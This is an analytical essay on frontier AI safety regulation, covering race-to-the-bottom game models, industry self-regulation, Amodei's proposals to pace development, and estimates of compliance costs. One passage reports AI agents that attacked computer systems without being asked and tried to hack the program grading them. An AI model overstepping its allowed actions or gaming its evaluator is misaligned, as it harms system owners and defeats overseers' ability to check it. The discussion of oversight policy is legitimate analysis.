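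Without a penalty, A earns more by skipping the tests whatever B does. If B tests, A makes 650 instead of 500, and if B skips, A makes 200 instead of 50. B faces the same choice, so both skip and each earns 200, although each would have earned 500 if both had tested. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each has a reason not to.

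A penalty of $250 million for skipping safety work reverses the choice. A and B now each lose money by skipping it, whatever the other does. Neither skips it, so neither pays the penalty, and each earns $300 million more than it would without the law. A developer can therefore have an honest commercial reason to ask for a rule that binds itself, as some did in September 2026. People who suspect that such requests are only an attempt to shut out smaller competitors overlook this reason.

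However, the expected penalty must exceed the extra $150 million that a company makes in this example by skipping the tests. If regulators discovered only one skipped test in ten, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 billion. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would make almost no difference. A company would need $5 billion in yearly turnover for the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover to reach $150 million, and even then the expected penalty would match the gain only if regulators caught every violation.

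Trust can sometimes replace part of the penalty. Askell and colleagues wrote the condition for a company to cooperate as

p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Here p is how likely the company thinks its rival is to take care. The other letters are the company's payoffs: a if both take care, b if only the company does, c if only the rival does, and d if neither does. In the table, a is 500, b is 50, c is 650 and d is 200, and no value of p makes testing the better choice. But if c fell to 450 because customers avoided a company that alone had skipped its tests, each company would test if it thought its rival was more than 75% likely to do the same. An outside auditor who could confirm that both were testing might then achieve as much as a fine.

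Besides trust, the formula shows that cooperation is easier when companies gain more from all being careful, when a careful company loses less if its rival cheats, when cheating brings a smaller gain, and when everyone does worse if everyone cheats. Askell and her co-authors noted that a single round of the game is too pessimistic, since developers compete again with every new model and can respond to a rival's conduct. But care comes in degrees, and a company that shortens its tests by a week may not be breaking any clear agreement.

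### Why drug makers do not race to the bottom

The same paper explains how competition gradually reduces developers' efforts on safety. A developer can use money and staff to make its system safer or to finish it sooner. In a race, finishing sooner is worth more, so the developer moves some of its safety spending to speed, and its rivals do the same. If they all cut safety by the same amount, they finish in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. In the extreme case, they keep cutting until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner.

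Competition alone doesn't seem to explain why companies cut corners. Drug makers also compete hard, and can earn a great deal by bringing a medicine to market sooner, but they don't seem to cut corners to the same degree. Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible explanation for the difference was that drug companies bear more of the consequences of their failures, through regulation, liability, industry rules and the market. Together these raise the "bottom" that a company can race to. They also suggested another possible explanation, that trying to build a strong technical lead may not be the best strategy in such races.

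Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, found that AI developers faced few of the pressures that push drug companies to be careful. A drug company has to test a drug extensively before regulators will let it onto the market, and if it cuts corners, it risks rejection, lawsuits and a ruined reputation. Patients and doctors prefer medicines with a proven record, and insurance gives companies another reason for caution. According to the paper, most AI applications needed little or no regulatory approval, and customers had trouble judging how safe a model was.

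The comparison shows that fierce competition and careful testing can exist together, but it doesn't show which of the four pressures contributes most to that testing, or that AI needs the same rules as medicine. A harmful drug mainly injures the people who take it, who then have good reason to avoid its maker. The harms that frontier AI laws address would fall largely on people who are not customers, so the market would probably protect them less well, which strengthens the case for a legal requirement. But drug regulators can require a trial that measures whether patients get better or worse. The trade groups that opposed SB 1047 were right that no comparable test exists for the chance that a frontier model will cause a catastrophe.

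### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far teams would cut their precautions in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

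For example, a team with a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9 scores 0.6. It loses to a less capable team with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.5, which scores 0.7. The winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if any team causes a disaster. If another team wins safely, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

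#### How careful the leader can afford to be

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The result then depends on the lead, Δ, which is the difference in capability between the top team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be about s − Δ, since that is its chance of avoiding disaster. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e) × s. It has no reason to overtake as long as

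s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s

Subtracting s from both sides and rearranging gives e × s ≤ Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1. This matches the paper's result, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model with the same formula.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. The runner-up could catch up only by dropping all its precautions. That would make a disaster certain, which is no better for the runner-up than losing. If enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The runner-up could now win with a safety level of 0.2, but its payoff would be 0.2, the same as it gets by losing (half of 0.4).

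A leader can therefore take more care if it is further ahead or if losing matters less to its rival. Bova and colleagues used this to study a "windfall clause", in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. Suppose the winner gives two thirds of the prize to causes that the companies value half as much as their own profits. By their formula, this halves the effective enmity. In the example with an enmity of 1, the leader's safety would rise from 0.2 to 0.4.

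More competitors usually make the race more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assign each team a random capability between 0 and a maximum. If that maximum is 2, enmity is 1 and every team's capability is public, the average chance of disaster in their model is 42% with two teams and 67% with five. Danger also rises as capability matters less to who wins. If it makes almost no difference, the teams take no precautions.

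#### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know different amounts, and they found the results surprising. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the chance of disaster is as follows:

- 0% if no team knows any team's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows every other's

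A team that knows nothing about capabilities has to choose one level of safety for every possible race, and here giving up a little safety would win too few extra races to justify the risk. Once capabilities are public, a team with a narrow lead knows that it is narrow and must cut its precautions to stay in front. The leading team can keep complete safety and still be sure of winning only if its lead is at least 1, which happens in a quarter of races between two such teams.

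In this model, no option is safer than one where teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. But making all capabilities public is not always the most dangerous option. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% if all capabilities are public and 78% if each team knows only its own.

This complicates the case for disclosure laws, because forcing developers to reveal how capable their unreleased models are could intensify a close race. But the finding applies to information about capabilities, and most frontier laws require safety plans and incident reports. Information about a rival's precautions can have the opposite effect, because a company that sees its rival taking care has less reason to fear being undercut. Developers also publish test scores for their models, so they already know a good deal about each other's released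 products.

#### Adding a regulator

The model has no government, but a commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, suggested adding one. Suppose a law sets a minimum safety level of 0.7 and every team obeys it. The runner-up can then no longer overtake the leader by going below 0.7. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can choose a safety level of almost 0.9 and still win, so the chance of disaster falls from 80% to just over 10%.

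The rule makes the leader safer than the law requires, because it protects the leader from being undercut. This may be the model's best argument for a mandate, but it depends on a regulator that can measure safety and detect every violation, which no regulator of frontier AI can yet do.

### Does the race model fit real companies?

Armstrong and his co-authors described their model as simple, and three of its assumptions make the race look worse than it may be.

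#### Safety does not always cost speed

In the model, every gain in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The LessWrong commenter objected that an AI has to be safe in some respects to be useful. Nobody will pay for a coding assistant that often deletes their files, so its developer has to fix that fault to compete.

The objection is correct for faults that customers notice. But Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on care speeds up development less than the same money spent elsewhere. That is plausible for much of what frontier laws require. Checking whether a model could help someone design a pathogen does not make the model better at writing code, and most customers would never notice if the developer skipped the check.

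#### The winner may not take everything

Several frontier developers have competed for years, and none has taken the whole market. Most of the danger disappears if a developer loses little by coming second. In the race model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 can choose complete safety without losing the race if enmity is 0.2 or less. In the game between two developers, both would test even with no penalty for skipping tests if the first to release took $600 million of the market instead of $800 million.

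Askell and colleagues accept that companies that enter a market later can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and see what regulators will allow. Some studies have found that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They describe their paper as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage. They also point out that a race can be harmful even without a finish line. A developer that stays slightly ahead may find it easier to hire scarce researchers and buy scarce chips, so it has a reason to hurry with every model.

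The beliefs of companies and governments about the prize matter as much as its true size. Some opponents of mandates argue that whoever wins AI will dominate the world. They cannot easily also claim that coming second is harmless. They are describing a race with high enmity, and in the model competitors take the least care in such a race. They could still argue that the enmity is between the United States and China, and that a law binding only American companies would not reduce it.

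#### Reputation and lawsuits also discourage carelessness

Huang's faith in market forces has some support from Askell and colleagues, who wrote that markets can produce safe products if companies and customers both know how dangerous a product is. A company that expects to do business for many years will also protect its reputation. Askell and colleagues also think that most people at AI companies want to avoid doing harm. They treated companies as interested only in profit to study a bad case, and warned that this view can be self-fulfilling.

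*Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, likewise acknowledges that developers have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe that would ruin their reputations and bring on regulation. But it argues that market incentives are only a rough substitute for the public interest, and that pressure to move quickly can still lead companies to spend too little on safety.

Reputation restrains companies only if people learn what they have done. Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, and Gillian Hadfield, one of Askell's co-authors, made this point in Fortune after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed hacking incidents in July 2026 (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026). They wrote that the public knew of the incidents only because the companies had chosen to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. The disclosures show that companies sometimes report their own failures,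 but not how many failures go unreported, and a company that expects bad publicity has a reason to stay silent.

Lawsuits can discourage carelessness that causes ordinary accidents, but a company can lose no more than it owns. A company worth $20 billion would lose the same amount whether a disaster cost $20 billion or $200 billion. Pressure from customers would also come too late, because they would learn about an irreversible catastrophe only after it had happened.

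Teams in the race model lose everything in a disaster, so they have as much reason to fear one as the company in this example. They still cut their precautions, because a disaster caused by a rival is just as bad for them. A team would be more careful if it faced a penalty that fell only on careless teams. A fine for skipping a required test can be such a penalty, even if no accident follows.

These replies show the conditions under which competition could lead developers to take too little care, but not how much care real developers give up. Only experiments and the companies' own conduct can show that. The economic models that followed in 2026 examine how much a common rule would help.

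### Voluntary standards and enforceable ones

If carelessness leaves every developer worse off, the developers could also agree on standards among themselves. Askell and colleagues expected them to try this, and discussed two precedents. Through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, American nuclear companies inspected one another's plants and shared good practice. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had a similar purpose, but researchers generally consider it less successful. One likely reason is that the nuclear institute has an agreement with a government regulator, which can monitor its work and impose sanctions.

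The Frontier Model Forum coordinates risk management among AI developers. According to an article in Lawfare, every major frontier developer except xAI belongs to it. The article contrasts the Forum with FINRA, through which American securities firms regulate themselves under government supervision. The Forum has no legal authority or government oversight, and membership is voluntary.

Third Way once opposed licensing but now supports something close to it. Its *Check Before Launch* (2026) proposes that the government examine frontier models before release and block any that fail. The paper describes most developers as responsible and cooperative, but points out that they can leave a voluntary arrangement at any time. It also notes that CAISI has a budget of $15 million and cannot reliably assess every model. A mandate would not solve that problem without more money, and a shortage of examiners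 would make the delays that objectors fear more likely.

Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, has made the general case for enforcement most often in 2026. "Power does not regulate itself," he wrote, criticizing the Trump administration's approach (*The empty national AI policy framework*). In September, he considered how to make AI developers' decisions serve the public interest (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published both articles. An earlier Brookings commentary, *With AI, we need both competition and safety*, warned that without uniform, enforceable standards some companies would cut corners for profit and leave society to bear the consequences.

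Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) applied this reasoning to a proposal from the companies. At a summit in France in June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American-led standards body, and Sam Altman told the governments there, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The article recommended accepting the offer only if governments and civil society took part and the standards were enforceable. It cited international rules on money laundering, which can land non-compliant countries on a financial blacklist, and the Basel III rules on bank capital, which national regulators enforce.

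Those precedents show that governments can give common standards legal or financial force. They are weaker evidence about catastrophic risk from AI, because a bank's capital is far easier to measure than the safety of a frontier model. Many of the duties the article proposes, such as giving other companies access to computing power, concern fair competition more than safety.

Askell and colleagues supported regulation with similar reservations. They warned that regulators who cannot assess a system's risk may be too strict or too lenient, and that badly designed rules can increase the danger. They noted that AI companies can move to another country fairly easily, so a national law might lead governments to compete for them by offering looser rules.

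## The case for rules only if they bind every competitor

Several large developers accept that competition discourages care, but they argue that one company cannot solve the problem by being careful on its own. In the earlier example of two developers, the company that tests loses profit if its rival skips the tests, and its caution does not make the rival's model safer. The large developers would therefore accept a legal requirement, and some now ask for one, provided it also binds their competitors.

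A company risks little by asking for rules that bind every competitor when no such law is likely soon, since it can keep working at full speed in the meantime. How it responds to a particular bill, and what it gives up before any law exists, are better evidence of its intentions than the request.

### One national standard in place of state laws

When OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, it and other technology companies said Congress should pass such laws, according to a Taipei Times (2024) editorial. A single federal law would avoid the patchwork of state rules that the industry complains about. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that state officials lack.

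Equal treatment of competitors is a weaker reason to wait for Congress. SB 1047 would have applied to any company that served Californians, so OpenAI's American rivals would have had the same duties. More than two years later, Congress had not passed a frontier-safety law. If every state had deferred to it, the United States would have had no mandate of this kind in 2026.

OpenAI's leaders have since asked more openly for government action. One of them, Greg Brockman, had also helped fund the campaign against state AI rules. Opposing state rules is consistent with preferring federal law, but also with wanting no law at all.

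Anthropic also wants a federal law, but Dario Amodei would let states go further in most areas. He wants the federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). California could then still demand an audit that Congress had not required, which a ceiling would prevent. Companies would therefore lose most of the uniformity that attracts them to a national standard, and the objection to a patchwork of state laws would remain.

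Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every safety law. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic for doing too little, agreed with him on both points. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) would let Congress override state frontier laws only on the specific matters the federal law covers. He saw more room for national rules on ordinary uses of AI, such as labelling generated content.

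### Amodei's case for slowing down together

Amodei set out his proposals in three essays in June, September and November 2026. His company sells frontier models and went public in November, so it could gain or lose a great deal from the laws he describes.

Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explained why Anthropic had until then asked mainly for disclosure laws. He argued that nobody knew what form the risks would take, and that a law written too early might create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary policy, where he said unimportant requirements could easily take up 95% of the effort. In saying so, he conceded much of the trade groups' complaint against SB 1047.

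He thought the position had changed once Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview showed how far frontier models could threaten computer security. He now wanted regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. A government agency or a licensed private tester would examine each model above a computing threshold for four risks:

- cyberattacks
- biological weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
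- automated research that could speed up the other three

The government could block or reverse a release, but only over these risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their model weights from theft and report incidents promptly. Abroad, Amodei wanted democracies to form a coalition that would coordinate safety rules, share chips among its members and deny them to adversaries.

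The June essay did not ask anyone to slow down. According to Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Amodei still thought in January that a slowdown was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless.

By 12 September Amodei had changed his mind, for two reasons he gave in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to do much of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack into the program that graded them. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over the entire internet, at a cost of hundreds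 of billions of dollars.

He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how a dangerous one would behave. Researchers could learn a great deal from current models. He believed the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, and they spent it on making models behave as intended. His plan had three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order.

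1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside assessors the kind of access its employees have. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and Amodei asked governments to require it of them.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
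3. **Coordination with authoritarian states.** Democratic governments seek an agreement with China and others as far as they can, and work out how to verify it.

The evaluators matter most for the other two steps. A company that cannot tell whether its rival has slowed down will probably assume it has not.

Amodei acknowledges that antitrust law makes coordination between companies difficult. It generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, since they could use such an agreement to keep prices high. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, dismissed the large developers' request for an exemption as "a ruse". The companies would not need a private agreement if Congress set the limits itself, an approach Amodei moved toward in his next essay.

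### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter summary of the plan, the principles would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. A developer assesses the risks each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
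2. A government agency or licensed outsiders test every frontier model. The government can block its training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
4. A developer waits before it uses a much stronger model to improve the next one.
5. Once a model reaches certain levels of capability, its developer cannot train or deploy it further without matching improvements in safety and security.

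The June plan focused on checks before release. But a developer can use a model for its own research months before releasing it, so those checks would come too late to limit self-improvement. The November principles therefore also cover training and internal use.

The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Under the 60-day version, a developer that finished training a much stronger model on 1 March could not use it to help build a successor until 30 April. Its researchers would keep using the previous model until then. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

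The fifth principle is harder to apply. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, supported giving the government power to block models but expected constant disputes because the science of assessing risk is so weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) preferred a cap on the computing power that companies devote to AI research. A regulator can measure computing power more easily than safety, though a cap would also slow harmless research.

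### The race to the top

Anthropic's original strategy, which did not depend on a law, was to show that careful practice can succeed and so lead staff, customers and rivals to demand or copy it. Amodei calls this a race to the top. Other companies can adopt the safety methods that Anthropic publishes. Amodei also asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He says once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

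The evidence is Amodei's own account of his company's recruiting, and he has an interest in believing that Anthropic improves the industry. Mowshowitz liked the mechanism but worried that candidates might cite a practice because they thought Anthropic wanted to hear it, which would mislead the other company about what matters to recruits.

Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A developer has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead of them, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. If Anthropic releases a stronger model with a new safeguard, its competitors may copy the safeguard, but they will also hurry to match the model. Amodei believes that Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

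Mowshowitz disagreed. He considers even Anthropic's standard of care "woefully inadequate", so he thinks drawing other companies into both races is a poor exchange. He also pointed out that Amodei thinks the race to the top works from second place, though less powerfully. If so, the strategy does not require Anthropic to lead.

Leading by example probably works best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost fairly little, such as publishing a risk report. When a company slows development, it gives up part of its lead, and its rivals benefit without slowing down themselves. This may explain why Amodei, who still describes the race to the top as a powerful force, now wants a law to govern the pace of development.

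### What the developers have committed to

Elon Musk responded to the September essay within hours by posting "Dario is right", and Altman said OpenAI would adopt similar steps, according to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026). Parekh adds that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia did not. Nvidia sells chips to all the frontier developers, so a slowdown could reduce its sales without giving it the protection from competitors that the developers might gain.

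Anthropic has made the most specific commitments. It has begun working with embedded evaluators. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable, though safety and security teams may use it. It delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh reports that the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.

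These steps require Anthropic to give something up, which calling for regulation does not. But Amodei calls them experiments, so the company can end them. Also, 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait he wants the law to impose.

OpenAI, Musk's SpaceX and Anthropic have all signed the White House Accord. But the Accord calls for an outside auditor who may see far less than an evaluator with an employee's access, so it is a weaker promise than the plan Altman and Musk endorsed.

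Global Times called OpenAI insincere for releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. But that release came before Amodei's essay, so it does not show that OpenAI broke its word.

### Do the leaders want protection from competitors?

Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) wrote that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the law to require. Karpf, who has analysed technology executives' manifestos for years, thinks Amodei is sincere, but noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

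Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, gave a harsher account. Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told it that the leaders wanted to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University expected established companies to absorb the cost of tests and audits while later entrants struggled. Global Times also noted that Amodei published his September essay the day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares. Zhang suggested the company could present slower revenue growth to investors as responsible leadership.

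Global Times has its own interests to defend, since Amodei wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But Trump's former adviser David Sacks also called the September proposal regulatory capture, and Stokel-Walker saw a similar conflict of interest.

The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. Tighter chip controls would hold back Chinese developers, whose cheaper models compete with Anthropic's. Measures against distillation, in which one company trains its model on the outputs of another's, would do the same. Limits on open-weight models would also help companies that keep their weights private, as Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) observed in July.

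The waiting period, by contrast, burdens the leader more than a follower, because the version Anthropic has adopted applies only to models that advance the frontier. The five principles would not cover most startups, but they would cover a challenger just reaching the frontier, and Liu's concern about later entrants applies to such a company.

Some large developers have also acted against the motive that critics attribute to them, which is to gain protection from cheap competitors. The technology writer Mike Masnick reports that OpenAI and Google signed Nvidia's open-weights letter a few days after its publication, once people had noticed that their names were missing. According to Just Security, OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined 179 AI companies that had urged the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models, although restrictions would have shielded them from that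 competition. This evidence does not apply to Anthropic, which did not sign Nvidia's letter. Anthropic said that it opposed a ban on open weights, but Masnick argued that it wanted to ban everything that made such models good.

A rule can benefit the company that asks for it and still protect the public, as the game between two developers showed. Anthropic's advantage therefore justifies examining each proposal closely, especially its thresholds, but not rejecting all of them.

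Karpf's objection to embedded evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are effective because the government sends them and can impose heavy fines. He thought embedded evaluators were more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. He said Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the employees they sit beside will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

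The November principles answer part of this objection, because under them the law would require evaluators and the government could block a model. Karpf also overstated how far Amodei relied on self-regulation, since the June essay had already asked for binding tests and a power to stop releases. But giving evaluators a legal right to enter a company does not settle who pays them or whether they may later work for it. Banking supervisors face similar temptations. A mandate could address these by funding evaluators from a levy and barring them from working for the company for some years afterward.

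### The assumption about China

No American law can bind every competitor, because some are in China. Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could stop model-sharing platforms and American cloud companies from offering a dangerous open-weight model, but would have much less effect on developers and data centres abroad. A mandate can therefore hold foreign companies to the same rules when they sell in the United States, but it cannot make them develop their models more slowly.

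Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's view that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. If they slowed by more, China could pull ahead, and Amodei thinks it could then dominate them militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei has asserted the rest of this argument without demonstrating it. A country may lead in solving mathematical problems and lag in robots or cyber defence. To turn a better model into military power, it also needs minerals, factories, energy and trained engineers. Bauschard also finds it contradictory that Amodei fears AI will escape human control yet assumes a Chinese AI would obey the Chinese state. If China's leaders believed America was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack before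 that happened.

Amodei had offered some support for the premise in a June essay, which compared a country three years behind in powerful AI to medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. The Decoder described the essay as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Anthropic has also argued, in a paper with two scenarios for 2028, that the countries that lead in AI will shape the rules and norms that govern it.

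The comparison with the Marines involves a three-year gap. According to Parekh, Amodei estimated in November that the American lead was rarely more than six to twelve months, and it is much less clear that a gap of that size would decide a war. It might if AI that builds better AI quickly widened a small lead, but that is a further assumption.

Those figures also create a problem for Amodei's plan. He wants an extra year or two for safety research, but says democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead, which is usually a year at most. To gain two years, they would have to lengthen that lead, which he hopes to do with chip controls, or persuade China to slow down too. His plan may therefore depend on its third step, although he expects some of the steps to be much harder than others.

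### Critics who want a longer slowdown

Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead allows, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that America is serious, and resume only if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can build it safely.

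The critics have also estimated how much delay the waiting period would cause. Lifland's group projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the delay to superintelligence.

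| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | about 2 months | 126 days |

The delay to superintelligence is longer than a single wait, presumably because each stronger model brings a new wait. But it is still modest, because researchers can keep working with a model that is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither is independent evidence for the other, and Lifland says the uncertainty is high.

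Olle Häggström thought even the slowdown Amodei proposed in September was too small. He compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and took Amodei to be proposing 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) raised its estimate of Amodei's speed to 85 km/h after Anthropic announced its 14-day wait.

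Lifland was less dismissive, calling the 14-day wait "non-negligible". He thought it useful for Anthropic to practise the technique, though he wanted the legally required version to last longer than 90 days. Amodei's proposal would let an agency extend the wait without a new law from Congress. But each extension would use up more of the lead over China that Amodei says democracies must keep.

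## What the requirements cost developers in time and money

In 2024 trade groups predicted that safety mandates would cost developers money and delay their products. Whether they were right depends on the compliance cost, which is the staff time, fees and computing power that a developer spends to meet a rule, plus any delay the rule causes. It includes only what the rule adds, so tests that a company already runs do not count.

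*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) puts the cost of a training run of 10²⁶ operations at roughly $100 million in 2023. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Of that daily revenue, 11%, or $20 million, was operating profit by the company's adjusted measure.

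### Paperwork and staff

Besides the safety plan and incident reports, SB 53 gives large developers regular but limited paperwork. According to *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, they must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model before releasing it. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. They must give employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

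The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act did not estimate the cost of the duties for general-purpose models, because lawmakers added them later. The US Commerce Department did produce an estimate for frontier developers in September 2024, when it proposed that companies with the largest models or computing clusters report to it every quarter. It expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculated that this was 333 hours per company, or about two months of one person's time.

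Three trade groups, including TechNet and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, told the department that its estimate was much too low. The head of a payments company suggested that the reports could cost a developer $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Trade groups have a reason to give high estimates, but official estimates are also unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which found that one agency had underestimated a burden by as much as $270 million and another had overestimated one by more than 12 million hours.

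The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, published Rinehart's attempt to produce better estimates with language models. Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate the hours needed to comply with several rules. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) describes a later exercise that did the same for New York's RAISE Act.

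| Requirement | Source of the estimate | Hours per company in the first year | Is it a rule for frontier developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | State's economists | 120 | No |
| California privacy risk assessments | Claude and Grok | 400–580 | No |
| California privacy risk assessments | ChatGPT | 90–250 | No |
| Proposed federal reporting rule | Commerce Department | 333 | Yes |
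| Proposed federal reporting rule | ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | 280–1,140 | Yes |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | Several language models | 1,070–2,810 | Yes |

The most striking comparison, 400–580 hours against an official estimate of 120, is for the risk assessments that California's privacy law requires of businesses that, for example, sell personal data. These assessments are unrelated to frontier safety. People often quote estimates for different laws as if they were interchangeable, and an article about the cost of "AI legislation" in general makes that mistake easy. Rinehart treats the state's privacy estimate as a lower bound for AI rules elsewhere because bills in Colorado and Connecticut contain similar provisions. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require different work from far fewer companies.

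The method is also weak. The three language models were prompted to act as compliance officers but had no timesheet data, and their estimates varied widely. ChatGPT's range for the privacy assessments included the official figure. For the federal reporting rule, ChatGPT's estimate was below the official one and Grok's was only slightly above it, at 380 hours, while Claude's was more than three times as high. Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs, but also called all of these estimates "heroic".

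Even the highest of these estimates is small for a frontier developer. Gemini's estimate for another California bill used a rate of $150 to $250 an hour for compliance work. At $250, the top estimate for the RAISE Act comes to about $700,000, which is under 1% of the 2023 cost of a training run at the laws' threshold and less than Anthropic's revenue every six minutes in the third quarter. Even if the estimate were five times too low, the paperwork would cost Anthropic less than half an hour's revenue. After the first year, the models' estimates fall to between 280 and 1,600 hours.

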